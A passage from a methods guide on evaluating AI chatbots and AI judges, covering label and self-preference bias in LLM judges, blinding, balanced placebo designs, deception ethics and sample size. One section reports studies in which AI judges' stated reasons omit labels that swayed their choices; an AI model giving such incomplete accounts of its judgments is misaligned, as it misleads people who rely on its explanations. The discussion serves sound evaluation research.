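These differences might make an effect smaller, but it does not seem to have disappeared in Nahar and colleagues' figures. Averaged over the three models, sound comments scored 3.38 with no stated author, 3.39 with a human author and 3.12 with an AI author. Comments with a fallacy scored 2.42, 2.49 and 2.35 respectively. The researchers also tried asking the models to reason step by step, and telling them that they were experts in logic. Across three models, three prompts and two kinds of comment, the human label got a higher rating than the AI label in all 18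 comparisons.

These comparisons reuse the same comments and models, so they aren't independent, but 18 out of 18 is still hard to attribute to chance. The average gap stayed between 0.17 and 0.20 points under all three prompts, so asking for careful reasoning did little to remove it. That gap is larger than the 0.13-point gap that *Label Effects* found among people and described as robust.

The models look stable mainly in comparison with the human participants, who rated a fallacy 0.82 points higher when told that a human rather than an AI had written it. For sound comments, the models were more sensitive to the supposed author than people were, with a gap of 0.27 points compared with almost none.

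Differences in statistical power may explain the rest of the disagreement. *Label Effects* covered 150 questions with two answers each and averaged 13 ratings per answer, so even a small shift would stand out. The fallacy study used 96 comments, with one whole-number rating of logic for each, and corrected for comparisons among five labels. It could easily miss a model's slight bias towards human authors that *Label Effects* would detect.

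The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. AI judges probably mark down texts labelled as AI-written, by a modest amount when they give ratings and by much more when they have to choose between similar texts. Unlike people, they don't seem to be lenient towards a human's bad arguments.

### Model names and a judge's own work

Labels that name a particular model can also affect AI judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write blog posts on ten topics, then judge all the posts with the true model names, false ones or none attached. The name "Claude" generally helped a post and "Gemini" hurt it. Gemini picked its own posts as the best 45.3% of the time without names, but only 11.3% of the time with the true names. Claude picked its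 own posts 60% of the time under their true name, but 18.5% of the time when they carried Gemini's.

The names changed these choices by up to 50 percentage points, but changed ratings of qualities such as coherence by no more than 12. This also suggests that labels affect choices between texts more than they affect ratings of each text on its own. The exact figures are unreliable because the study used only 30 posts and no significance tests, and reputations have probably changed since these 2025 models were current. Even so, a benchmark that shows model names to its judge could partly rank the models by reputation.

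A judge may also favour text because it is supposedly its own. Researchers have often reported this self-preference, but a model that rates its own writing highly may just write well or like a familiar style. To remove style, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 instead of writing text. The models then scored their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7.

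Without labels, most models scored their own selections higher on average. For the eight models that used the scale properly, this overall advantage disappeared after the researchers accounted for how good each selection was and how harsh each judge was. The researchers then labeled selections "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The label "your own selection" raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the other label, regardless of which model had made the selection.

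Chae and colleagues also compared these scores with the unlabelled ones. Six of the ten models gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as someone else's. Three made only one of these changes, and one gave lower scores under both labels.

The effect was smaller and less uniform for full research proposals, which the models rated from 1 to 10. Telling a model that a proposal was its own raised the proposal's overall score by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. This could matter when a model reviews and revises its own drafts, because the prompt often makes clear whose draft it is.

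### The reasons judges give

Developers often ask an AI judge to explain its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these explanations reveal when a judge has relied on a label, using six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. Each model was shown pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of creative texts, and it chose one from each pair and gave a short reason. The researchers labeled both texts in a pair, then swapped the labels to see whether the choice changed.

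The judges preferred texts labelled as human to texts labelled as a language model's, and preferred both to texts of unknown origin. On the factual questions, an "expert" label helped more than a human one. Yet the judges rarely mentioned the source in more than 2% of their reasons.

For the source labels, this is less serious than it sounds, because swapping them changed GPT-4o's choices on the factual questions by only about 6 percentage points. The label made no difference in most pairs, so even a judge that reported every influence on its choices would have needed to mention it in only a small share of its explanations.

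The clearer evidence comes from labels that dated a text to 1950 or 2025. On creative texts, swapping the dates changed Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, yet the dates never appeared in its reasons. On the factual questions, the dates appeared in about half of the reasons from Gemma 3 and Qwen3, but swapping them still changed the models' choices by 37 and 32 points. A judge's explanation is therefore a poor test for label effects. Repeating the comparison with the labels swapped is more reliable, and if the judge doesn't need the labels, removing them avoids the problem.

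## Choosing comparison arms and blinding participants

An evaluator can hide a label from an AI judge just by editing the prompt. People are harder to blind because they have usually formed an opinion of AI before a study starts and pick up clues during it. The evaluator therefore has to plan what to compare the AI with, what to tell participants, and how much to hide from them.

### Neutral instructions

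The simplest precaution is to describe the AI to every participant in the same plain words. "You will use a chat assistant to write a job application" is enough. The text shouldn't name the product, call it new or advanced, or hint at what the researchers hope to find. The same applies to the advertisement, the consent form and any banner above the chat window.

Even a short factual notice may affect how participants respond. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used the same flattering chatbot, and only the banner above it differed between groups. The researchers made "This chatbot is AI, not human" a separate condition and compared it with no banner. The word "AI" can also affect perceptions. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* cites an experiment by Langer and others in which people thought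 the same system was more complex and competent when it was called "AI" than when it was called a "computer".

Recruitment advertisements can bias a study's results before participants read any instructions. The best-known example comes from cognitive training, where researchers test whether games or memory exercises improve people's other mental abilities. In 2016, Foroughi and colleagues recruited people with two flyers. One advertised "Brain Training & Cognitive Enhancement", and the other just invited people to take part in a study. Everyone then did the same training. Only the people who had answered the brain-training flyer improved their test scores, according to George Mason University's *Positive Results From Brain Training Programs May Stem From Placebo Effects*.

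The flyer may have raised people's expectations or attracted a different kind of person. Masurovsky (2020), in *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, notes that the two groups were equally good at the training tasks, but that the brain-training group believed more strongly that people can change their intelligence. *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects* raises the possibility that this belief confounded the result. Waltrip (2020), in *Open-Label Placebo Cognitive Training May Be Ineffective for Cognitive Improvement*, used a similar pair of flyers with psychology students and also found some unexpected differences in performance.

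An evaluator can avoid this unfair comparison by recruiting everyone with the same advertisement and then assigning them to groups at random. But an advertisement like "Try our breakthrough AI" could still fill every group with enthusiasts, and the results might not apply to anyone else. Cognitive training studies probably often have this problem, since Foroughi and colleagues found that 17 of 19 earlier studies had openly advertised what they were testing. For a study of video games, Gonçalves (2026) instead invited people to a test of visual attention and didn't mention the games.

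Neutral wording leaves people with the beliefs they already had, which may not be neutral. In *Expectation effects in working memory training* (2022), Parong, Seitz and colleagues told some students that training would improve their mental performance and others that it would worsen it. When asked how well such training works, on a 7-point scale with 4 as neutral, the encouraged students averaged 5.24 and the discouraged ones 4.07. Most people expect cognitive training to help, so the discouraging message only lowered ratings to about neutral.

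Participants also make assumptions about what the instructions leave out. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, told people that relationship advice came from a human, that it came from an AI, or nothing about who wrote it. They later excluded 288 of the 931 participants for misremembering what they had been told. The final sample included 268 people told "AI", 218 told "human" and only 155 told nothing. If the groups started out equal in size, about half of those told nothing misremembered, compared with about 14% of those told "AI". Many of them had probably assumed an author and later remembered being told who it was. Excluding them also makes the comparison less fair, because the people left in the unlabelled group may be unusually attentive.

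Using the same text in every group is still worthwhile because it gives the groups similar beliefs on average at the start, but those beliefs can diverge as soon as people see what they are getting.

### What to compare the AI with

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot helps people write job applications. It could give the comparison group any of the following:

| Comparison group gets | What this controls for | How it can fail |
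|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Practice and the passage of time | People know they have missed out |
| The chatbot later (a waiting list) | The same, with less disappointment | People may put off the work until they have the chatbot |
| Another plausible aid, such as a writing guide (an active control) | Time, attention and having some help | People may expect less from the guide |
| A weaker model in the same chat window | Nearly everything except the model's ability | People may notice that it is weak, and the result doesn't show whether either model beats no help |
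| A sham AI | The belief that an AI is helping | It is hard to fake and requires deception |

People who know they did not get the chatbot may lose interest (resentful demoralisation), which makes the chatbot look more helpful than it is. Others may work harder to show that they can manage without it (the John Henry effect), which makes it look less helpful than it is. Both can happen in the same group, so the average score may not reveal either.

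An active control gives every participant something, but Boot, Simons and colleagues argued in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (2013) that it controls for placebo effects only if both groups expect the same improvement. They looked at studies in which people who played fast action games improved more on tests of attention and perception than people who played slower games such as Tetris. In two surveys of 200 people each, participants saw a clip of one game and descriptions of the tests, then said whether playing the game would improve their scores. People expected the action game to help more on the same tests where the earlier studies had found larger gains, according to the University of Illinois' *Placebo effect largely ignored in psychological intervention studies*.

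The surveys show only that the active control failed to rule out a placebo effect, not that expectations caused the gains. Anyone who watches a frantic shooting game can guess that it trains quick visual attention, and the guess may be right.

Parong and colleagues tested whether expectations could produce gains like these. They varied what students heard and gave them either working memory training or a trivia game. Halfway through, they reinforced the message with a test they had secretly made easier or harder. On tests shortly after the training ended, students with positive expectations did better, and so did those who had trained their memory. The two effects seemed to add together, so expectation alone did not account for the benefit of training. The researchers then revealed the deception and repeated the tests about a week later. The benefit of training remained, but the effect of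 expectation was no longer statistically significant, either because the students knew the truth or because the effect had worn off.

The evidence is thin, though, especially for expectation. The researchers analysed only 125 of the 193 people who finished, and their p-values for the first round of tests (0.044 for expectation and 0.027 for training) are about half of what the standard test would give. Gonçalves used a short video to raise people's expectations of a virtual reality shooting game and found no improvement in visual attention, but the main comparison had only 77 people and could have missed a small effect. Expectations may therefore distort some comparisons with an active control but not others, and an evaluator can't easily predict which.

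It is easier to match expectations beforehand. Boot and colleagues suggest showing both treatments to a separate group of people and asking what they would expect from each. If people expect much more from the chatbot than from the writing guide, the company can choose a more impressive guide or describe it more favourably. Cognitive-training researchers have been slow to take such precautions. Of the 19 studies from 2016 to 2018 that Masurovsky reviewed, nine had an active control and four measured expectations.

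An active control also has to be as engaging as the treatment. *Working Memory Training and Speech in Noise Comprehension in Older Adults* points out that the easy placebo version of one memory programme seems to work no better than no training. If so, the full programme may have looked effective only because it was more engaging. A chatbot that holds a lively conversation could have the same advantage over a PDF used as the control.

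The most closely matched comparison arm is usually a weaker model in the same window, with the same name and instructions. It resembles what Masurovsky calls an active-ingredient control, which removes only the feature that is supposed to produce the effect. For example, researchers compared a game meant to train multitasking with a single-task version of the same game. The weaker model shouldn't be too weak. If it were as poor as ELIZA, participants would soon notice and be disappointed, which would make the better model look better by comparison.

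A sham AI is best suited to studies of help that works in the background, such as adjusting a cursor or choosing the next puzzle. For the computer mouse study, the researchers built fake settings menus and connection screens. This wouldn't work for an ordinary chatbot, because people would notice if it didn't answer. Canned encouragement might pass for a poor chatbot, but it could also help people, so it might not be inert. The mouse researchers deliberately left out a working AI because each student tried every version, and experiencing real help could have changed how they used or judged later versions. A study that needs both a sham and a working AI should give them to different people.

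### Crossing what people hear with what they get

None of these comparison groups can show on its own how much of a result comes from the model and how much from its description. A two-by-two design can. Placebo researchers use a version called the balanced placebo design, in which half of the participants hear something false:

| | Gets the old model | Gets the new model |
|---|---|---|
| **Told it is the old model** | A (true) | B (false) |
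| **Told it is the new model** | C (false) | D (true) |

Comparing B with A, or D with C, gives the model effect. Comparing C with A, or D with B, gives the belief effect. An ordinary product test compares only D with A, so it gives the combined effect.

Psychologists used the design to separate the effect of alcohol from the effect of believing one has drunk it. They served people either vodka and tonic or plain tonic, and misled half of each group about which drink they had. In *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (2005), Miller, Wendler and Swartzman report that similar experiments with caffeine, nicotine and other drugs also found effects of expectation, but they knew of none with patients. Fuhr and Werle used the design outside drug research in *Mental Training for Better Achievement* (2018), with 103 people who listened to either a mental training tape or a philosophy lecture.

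A simpler version gives everyone the placebo and varies only what they are told. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* (Enck, Klosterhalfen and Zipfel, 2011) calls this the half design. The sham AI experiments with word puzzles and computer mice use a similar design. They can show how a description affects people who get no real help, but not whether it has the same effect on people with a working AI.

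The main weakness of the balanced design is that people notice when the description is wrong. In *An Evaluation of the Balanced Placebo Design in Alcohol Administration Research* (1994), 44% of the people who were told they would get no alcohol but were given some reported having drunk it. Only 6% of those who were told their tonic water was alcohol realized that it wasn't. In *The balanced placebo design*, Lyvers and Maltzman gave 80 people drinks and found that even a moderate dose of alcohol overrode what they had been told. They concluded that the design can't separate the effect of alcohol from the effect of what people are told. Other researchers tried to make the instructions more believable. *Improving credibility of instructions in the balanced placebo design* describes telling some people that a nonexistent second drug was making them feel drunk.

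The tonic-water lie isn't always as convincing as the 6% suggests. In *Alcohol and morality*, 65.8% of the placebo group correctly said that their drink had contained no alcohol. But they answered after the researchers had explained the study, so some may have realized this only then.

With chatbots, participants may see through either lie. Someone told they have an old model may become suspicious when it fixes a difficult program in seconds, as may someone told they have an advanced model when it makes an obvious mistake. If people in group B realise that they have a better model than they were told, their expectations rise, and the comparison of B with A then includes some of the effect of belief that it was meant to exclude. The design therefore works best with models of similar ability and fairly short tasks.

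It also works well for texts, since a reader can't easily prove a label wrong. Festor and colleagues' experiment on relationship advice had this structure, plus the group that heard nothing. These are the average ratings of the advice out of 5:

| True author | Told "human" | Told nothing | Told "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

Participants rated GPT-4's advice 0.39 to 0.49 points higher than the human advice, whatever they had been told about who wrote it. Compared with the "human" label, the "AI" label lowered ratings by only 0.12 points for human advice and 0.22 for GPT-4's, and the overall effect of the labels missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance. But the researchers had deliberately used the texts that earlier readers found most human, which made the "human" label easy to believe even on GPT-4's advice, and the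 "AI" label harder to believe on any of the texts. The "AI" label might have mattered more on texts that sounded like an AI.

Enck and colleagues propose a balanced crossover design without false labels. In a chatbot version, researchers would tell all participants that they will use both models, but not in which order. Some participants would actually get the same model twice. If they still rated the two sessions differently, the model couldn't be the reason, though practice or boredom could be. The design still involves deception, because some participants never get the second model. As of 2011, Enck and colleagues knew of no study that had used it.

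### What blinding can hide

Blinding avoids false descriptions by telling all participants that they may have either model. It works well for short texts because readers often can't tell who wrote them, as Zhu and colleagues found. But even then it isn't perfect. Festor and colleagues chose advice texts that sounded human, but the human-written ones had scored 4.87 out of 5 for humanness, compared with 4.40 for those GPT-4 wrote.

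A conversation gives people many more clues. One model may answer faster, use more bullet points, refuse more requests or say its name when asked. Evaluators can remove many of these clues by using one chat window, setting the same delay and length limit, and instructing both models not to identify themselves. *Improving Neurological Health in Aging Via Neuroplasticity-Based Computerized Exercise*, a plan for a brain-training trial, similarly puts the training and control games on the same platform. But changing a model's style also changes the product, so if a company will sell a chatbot that writes long answers, a test that shortens them may underrate or overrate it.

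Blinding cannot hide differences in ability. Parong and colleagues say that whatever makes a cognitive training treatment work will also make it look and feel different from one that doesn't. Similarly, a person who gets three good answers in a row may conclude that they have the better model and then rate it higher. This is less worrying than recognising a brand from its writing style, because the belief comes from how well the model performed. But the belief can still exaggerate the difference between models if the person overlooks mistakes that they would have noticed in the other one. Asking people which model they think they had, and why, helps to distinguish these two sources of belief.

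An evaluator can't blind participants to whether they have an AI at all, but can blind the people who score their work. If participants write a report with or without a chatbot, the graders should see only the finished reports, in random order and without the chat logs. Otherwise they may be more lenient towards one group, as readers were towards faulty arguments labelled as human. Graders may still recognise an AI's phrasing. Putting every report in the same format removes some clues, but rewriting the text could change its quality. It is safer to score things that leave less room for opinion, such as whether a program runs or a plan includes the necessary steps.

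Blinding the graders does not correct for changes in the participants. If the people without a chatbot gave up early, their reports really are worse, and a fair grader will score them lower.

Staff who know about a deception can also reveal it to participants. In the mouse study, a supervisor read each description aloud and knew that it was false. Enck and colleagues describe one of their own experiments, in which everyone got a placebo but even the staff believed they were running a full balanced design. Many AI evaluations can avoid the problem by running online with written instructions.

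### Deceiving participants

Miller and colleagues argue that the balanced placebo design involves more deception than other placebo studies, although its supporters once denied this. In a blinded trial, patients know that they may get either treatment, so the researchers withhold information but don't lie. In the balanced design, researchers tell half of the participants something the researchers know to be false. Likewise, in an AI evaluation, telling participants "you will use one of two models" withholds information, but telling them "you will use our newest model" when it is the oldest is a lie.

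Miller and colleagues have several objections to deceiving participants. People can't give informed consent to a study that researchers have misdescribed, and some might have refused if they had known the truth. Some are upset when they find out. People in everyday life often lie to be kind, but researchers deceive participants to benefit science rather than the participants themselves.

The American Psychological Association allows deception only if the study's value justifies it and there is no workable alternative. Researchers must not deceive participants about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when the participant finishes and at the latest when data collection ends, and let participants withdraw their data.

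In AI studies, explaining the deception afterwards (debriefing) also prevents harm. Someone who was told that a chatbot gives reliable medical advice might keep using it after the study, so researchers should say plainly which claims were false. Participants who were lied to may use their right to withdraw data more often than others, which can affect the results, so researchers should report how many people withdrew from each group.

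Miller and colleagues don't think debriefing is enough, since it comes after people have decided to take part. They recommend "authorized deception", in which the consent form warns that researchers have deliberately misdescribed parts of the study and will explain them at the end. An AI study could tell everyone, "Some descriptions of the AI in this study may be inaccurate." Miller and colleagues want a stronger warning than this, because they object to "may" when the researchers already know that they will mislead some participants.

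A warning could make people suspicious and spoil the experiment. Early evidence suggests that it doesn't, but this evidence is weak. In one experiment that Miller and colleagues describe, 68 psychology students read a transcript from a real rape trial and heard either the true verdict or a false one. Half had first read that they might be "purposefully misinformed", and this made no difference to whom they held responsible. A sample that small could easily miss an effect, and psychology students may expect to be deceived anyway. Enck and colleagues cite a later experiment on placebo pain relief in which authorized deception also didn't spoil the data. If every group gets the same warning, the comparison between them remains fair, although the descriptions may influence participants less than they would without it.

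Researchers should be especially careful when participants already depend on them. Miller and colleagues think doctors shouldn't deceive their own patients for research, because patients rely on them for honest advice. A company that experiments on paying customers is in a somewhat similar position. Making the consent process part of the deception is also questionable, because people need to be able to trust that safety questions are real. To make their fake biosensor more convincing, the mouse researchers asked people to confirm that they had no heart or circulatory conditions, and excluded one person on that basis.

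Some studies can avoid lying to participants. Medical researchers sometimes tell patients that they will get a painkiller but not when, then compare its effect when patients see it given and when they don't. A company could tell consenting users that it will switch them to a new model at some point during the month, then compare their work before and after the hidden switch. It could announce the switch to other users, chosen at random, to see what the announcement adds. Miller and colleagues note that such designs can't fully separate a treatment from expectations, because nobody gets the announcement without the treatment.

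## Measuring beliefs and analysing the results

People may not believe the description they get of a model, and they may guess which model they are using even if nobody tells them. So evaluators have to measure beliefs as well as ratings. But some of the obvious ways to correct for those beliefs in the analysis make the results worse.

### What to ask and when

Before assigning anyone to a group, the evaluator can ask how often people use chatbots and what they think of AI. Group assignment can't affect the answers, so they show whether the groups started out alike. Morabito and colleagues asked about use and comfort, and found that neither changed how strongly their descriptions affected people. But they point out that these questions don't measure opinions about a particular model.

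The most important time to ask about expectations is after people have read the description but before they use the AI. Kloft and colleagues had participants practise the letter task 50 times before predicting their scores, so that they knew how hard it was. After use, the evaluator can repeat the questions in the past tense, but the answers then reflect both what people expected and what happened. In a long study, asking more than once is worthwhile. *Development of an attention-touch control for manual cervical distraction*, a trial of a treatment for neck pain, gave patients the same questionnaire after an introductory video, after the first treatment and before the last one.

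That questionnaire was the credibility/expectancy questionnaire, which psychotherapy researchers developed. Credibility means how logical and convincing a treatment seems, and expectancy means how much people think they will improve. Here are its six questions, adapted to a chatbot that helps with job applications:

| Measures | Question | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | How logical does this kind of help seem? | 1 to 9 |
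| Credibility | How successful do you think it will be in improving your application? | 1 to 9 |
| Credibility | How confident would you be in recommending it to a friend? | 1 to 9 |
| Expectancy | How much improvement do you think there will be? | 0 to 100% |
| Expectancy | How much do you feel it will help? | 1 to 9 |
| Expectancy | How much improvement do you feel there will be? | 0 to 100% |

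Devilly and Borkovec (2000), in *Psychometric properties of the credibility/expectancy questionnaire*, tested the questionnaire mainly on 123 Vietnam veterans and their wives and 67 people with an anxiety disorder. In both samples, the answers fell into the same two clusters, credibility and expectancy. Among the anxious patients, higher expectancy went with a larger fall in daily anxiety (a correlation of 0.39), while credibility didn't significantly predict any outcome. An evaluator should therefore keep the two scores separate, since someone may find it plausible that a chatbot is the newest model and still not expect it to help them.

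The questions use different scales, so researchers convert each answer to standard deviations from the average before adding them up. They have to use the average of all participants, because converting each group separately would give both groups an average of zero and hide the difference between them.

The wording is easy to adapt. For example, *USleep*, a trial of audio programmes for better sleep, asked about an "app feature" instead of a therapy. But the improvement scale starts at 0%, so participants can't report that they expect to get worse, which makes it a poor choice for studying a nocebo effect. Kloft and colleagues' speed question, a slider from 0 (slower) to 100 (faster), works better because people can also predict a decline.

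Technology researchers more often use performance expectancy items, such as "I expect that using this chatbot will increase my productivity". Morabito and colleagues averaged four of these with questions about ease of use and one about how much people planned to use the chatbot. The average can't show which of these beliefs the description changed. Asking people to predict a number is often more informative. To compare predictions with real scores, Kloft and colleagues asked people how many of 200 letters they would get right with the AI and without it.

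Asking people what they expect can also create an expectation. "How much improvement do you think there will be?" implies that there will be some, and a person who has just predicted a large improvement may want to report one later. Political scientists have studied the similar question of whether asking people's opinion before an experimental treatment distorts the treatment's effect. According to *repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, an influential 2021 paper largely dismissed this concern, but relied on just six experiments with fairly professional survey-takers.

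To check whether asking participants about their expectations increases the description's effect on their ratings, an evaluator can ask only a random half of them. If the description has a larger effect on the ratings of that half, the questions probably contributed. The evaluator can instead ask a separate group of people who never use the AI. This leaves the main study unchanged but doesn't measure what any particular participant believed.

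### Reading the description and believing it

A manipulation check can test whether participants remember what they were told or whether they believe it, and researchers often report a memory check as if it also established belief. Morabito and colleagues made participants answer three questions about the web page correctly before they could start. This shows that participants had read the page, but someone could correctly answer that the page gave the model top marks for reasoning without believing it. In Kloft and colleagues' replication, people who had passed a test on the negative description still expected to work faster with the AI.

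Researchers need to measure belief with a separate question. Kloft and colleagues asked participants, "Did you believe that an AI system was implemented to adapt task pace?", but only after revealing the deception, which may have changed some answers. The question also didn't cover whether participants believed the AI would help or hurt them, which was the difference between the two descriptions.

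It is better to ask participants what they believe before they use the chatbot, with a scaled question about the exact claim, such as "How likely is it that this chatbot is the company's newest model?" Mixing this question in with others makes it less obvious that the claim might be false. The evaluator should also ask people who got the plain description, since some of them will believe they have the newest model too.

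### Whether people guessed their group

In a blinded study, the evaluator wants to find out whether participants could tell which model they had. The usual method is to ask them to guess, with "I don't know" as an option. In 2004 the biostatistician Heejung Bang and others proposed a simple index for each arm of a trial:

Index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ everyone in the arm

Suppose 100 people use the new model. If 60 guess correctly that it is new, 25 guess wrongly and 15 don't know, the index is (60 − 25) ÷ 100 = 0.35, with a 95% interval from about 0.18 to 0.52. The index would be 1 if everyone guessed right, −1 if everyone guessed wrong, and 0 if equal numbers guessed right and wrong. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, give 0.2 and 0.3 as rough limits for acceptable blinding, but warn against relying on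 them too much.

An index above zero shows that people in that arm guessed right more often than wrong, but they may have done so without being able to tell the models apart. For example, if most people guess "new" because they hope for the new model, whichever one they have, the index could be 0.35 in the new-model arm and −0.35 in the old-model arm. If it is 0.35 in both arms, people could tell the models apart.

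Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe an acupuncture trial in which all 42 patients who got real acupuncture guessed that it was real, which gives a blinding index of 1, the worst possible score. But 19 of the 21 patients who got the sham also thought it was real, so their arm scored −0.81. Looking only at the first arm, we would conclude that the blinding failed completely, even though patients in the two arms had almost the same beliefs.

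For this reason, Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, prefer to compare the share of people in each arm who make the same guess. They would also remove the "I don't know" option. In a heart trial that some of them run, 29% of patients at one hospital chose it and 72% at another, a difference that probably reflects how the staff asked more than how well the blinding worked. Without that option, however, people who have no idea may skip the question.

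Muñoz Laguna and colleagues also analyse a trial in which cardiologists judged whether an AI or a sonographer (an ultrasound specialist) had made an initial interpretation. The index was 0.07 for the AI's work and 0.09 for the sonographers'. With about 3,500 judgments, both values are reliably above zero, so the blinding was imperfect. It was still quite good, since the cardiologists were right in only 57% of the cases where they made a guess.

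The timing of the guess matters a great deal for chatbots. Imagine two models that look and sound exactly alike. The new one solves the user's problem 70% of the time and the old one 40%. Users whose problem is solved guess "new", and everyone else guesses "old". The index is then 0.40 in the new-model arm (70% right, 30% wrong) and 0.20 in the old-model arm (60% right, 40% wrong). Users could tell the models apart only by how well they worked, so a high index after use can be a sign of a good product.

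Petroff and colleagues recommend asking participants about their beliefs before the treatment has had time to work, but late enough to detect a leak. With a chatbot, that might mean asking after the first reply and again at the end. Asking for reasons also helps, though not always. Patients in the heart trial sometimes said they had definite information when they were guessing or had interpreted some small sign in an improbable way.

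### Why adjusting for expectations is not enough

Hiding the models' identities is better than adding measured expectations to the statistical model as a covariate, which means comparing people in the two groups who had the same expectations. Morabito and colleagues recommend either method.

Suppose one group gets the old model and knows it, and the other gets the new model and knows it. The models are in fact equally good, and expectations have no effect on ratings. Half of each group are AI enthusiasts, who expect more and also give higher ratings:

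| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Expect 4, rate 4 | Expect 5, rate 4 |
| Enthusiasts | Expect 5, rate 5 | Expect 6, rate 5 |

Both groups give an average rating of 4.5, so comparing the averages correctly shows no difference between the models. Among people who expected a 5, those rating the new model are sceptics whose expectations rose because of the publicity, and they give it a 4, while those rating the old model are enthusiasts whose expectations fell because of its age, and they give it a 5. Adjusting for expectations therefore makes the new model wrongly appear one point worse than the old one, and wrongly suggests that expectations strongly affect ratings.

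Adjusting for expectations measured after the announcement goes wrong because the announcement changed them, so people with equal expectations in the two groups are no longer comparable. Asking about enthusiasm beforehand would help, but something else may always affect both expectations and ratings. Adjusting for answers given before assignment is safe and makes the estimate more precise, but it can't remove the effect of a later announcement.

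Measurement error also limits how well evaluators can adjust for beliefs. When Devilly and Borkovec gave anxious patients the questionnaire twice, a week apart, the two expectancy scores correlated at 0.82. If about a fifth of the variation in a score is noise, adjusting for the score leaves at least about a fifth of the belief effect in place. Expectations that people report after use are worse, because they partly reflect the model's quality, and adjusting for them removes some of the effect that the evaluator wants to measure.

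Randomising the description solves the main problem, which is that participants' existing attitudes to AI could explain a difference in ratings between descriptions. In a two-by-two design that crosses model with description, random assignment spreads sceptics and enthusiasts evenly, on average, over both descriptions of each model. Researchers can then use the measured expectations to check whether the descriptions changed them as intended.

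Comparing ratings under different descriptions of a chatbot measures the effect of reading a description, rather than of believing it. An evaluator can estimate the effect of believing it by assuming that the description changes ratings only through that belief and makes nobody less likely to hold it. Suppose that calling a chatbot advanced raises its average rating by 0.3 points, and raises the share of people who believe it is advanced from 20% to 80%. Under these assumptions, acquiring the belief raises ratings by an average of 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5 points among people whose minds the description changed. The first assumption fails if participants can also tell from the description which answer the researcher wants.

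### Leaving out people who did not believe

Dropping participants who didn't believe the description undoes the random assignment, though it may seem reasonable because they never received the intended treatment. Suppose 100 people read that a chatbot is advanced, and the description doesn't affect anyone's rating. Fifty of them like chatbots and rate this one 6, and the other 50 rate it 4. The description convinces 40 of those who like chatbots and 10 of the others. Keeping only the 50 believers raises the average rating from 5 to 5.6, even though the description had no effect.

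If the researcher keeps only the believers, the average is (40 × 6 + 10 × 4) ÷ 50 = 5.6. A similar group that reads a plain description, with nobody dropped, averages 5.0. The study then reports a 0.6-point effect from a description that did nothing. Grouping people by the motive they perceived in a chatbot, instead of the one they had read about, has the same flaw.

The main analysis should include all participants in their randomly assigned groups, whatever they believed. Researchers can also report the result for those who believed the AI's description, as long as they don't present it as the effect of the description. They can safely exclude people for something that happened before assignment, such as failing an attention test on the first page.

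Excluding participants for careless work can bias the results if the description they read affected their effort. Someone who reads that a model is weak, for example, may give up on it sooner. Morabito and colleagues removed ten people who had barely used the chatbot or had strayed from the task, and recruited replacements. They made these decisions before looking at the results and without knowing which description each person had seen, which prevents deliberate or unconscious selection. This doesn't rule out an effect of the description on effort, but with only ten people out of 172 excluded, it can't have mattered much. It could matter in a study that excludes a third of its participants.

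### How many participants a study needs

As a rule of thumb, a study comparing two groups needs about 16 ÷ d² people in each, where d is the true difference between the group means, measured in standard deviations. This gives the study an 80% chance (its power) of finding a significant difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 16 is rounded up from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² = 15.7, where 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 provides the 80% power.

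| Difference (d) | People per group | A result of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 | |
| 0.66 | 37 | Oversold against undersold models, perceived intelligence before use (Morabito and colleagues) |
| 0.43 | 87 | The same groups, expected usefulness and ease of use |
| 0.3 | 178 | |
| 0.26 | 237 | Placebo against no treatment, patients' own reports in the 2010 medical review |
| 0.13 | 947 | The same review, observers' reports |

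Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of people needed, because d is squared in the sample-size formula. Morabito and colleagues had 54 people per description, enough to reliably detect a difference of about d = 0.54. That was adequate for first impressions of intelligence, but not for whatever smaller difference remained after three tasks. They based the sample size on an 18-person pilot and acknowledge that estimates from so few people are noisy.

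Interactions take many more people to detect. Testing whether a description helps the new model more than the old one means subtracting one difference from another, and each has its own random error. Each of the four groups then needs about 32 ÷ d² people. For an interaction of 0.3 standard deviations, that is about 360 per group and 1,400 in total, four times as many as for a simple difference of the same size. Interactions are also usually smaller than the effects they modify. In the invented example of the old and new chatbots, the interaction was 0.2 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, detecting it would take about 3,200 people.

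Collecting more ratings from each person makes the individual averages less noisy, but it doesn't replace recruiting more people, because one person's ratings all reflect the same attitude to AI.

### When a study finds no difference

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that there is no difference, or only that the study was too small to detect one. An equivalence test distinguishes between these. The researcher decides in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, called the margin, and then rules out larger differences in either direction if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

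Suppose differences below 0.3 standard deviations don't matter, and two studies each find that a description raises ratings by 0.05 standard deviations. With 200 people per group, the 90% interval runs from −0.11 to 0.21, so any effect is too small to matter. With 50 per group, the interval runs from −0.28 to 0.38, so an effect that matters is still possible. Neither result is statistically significant, and a careless writer would describe both as "no effect".

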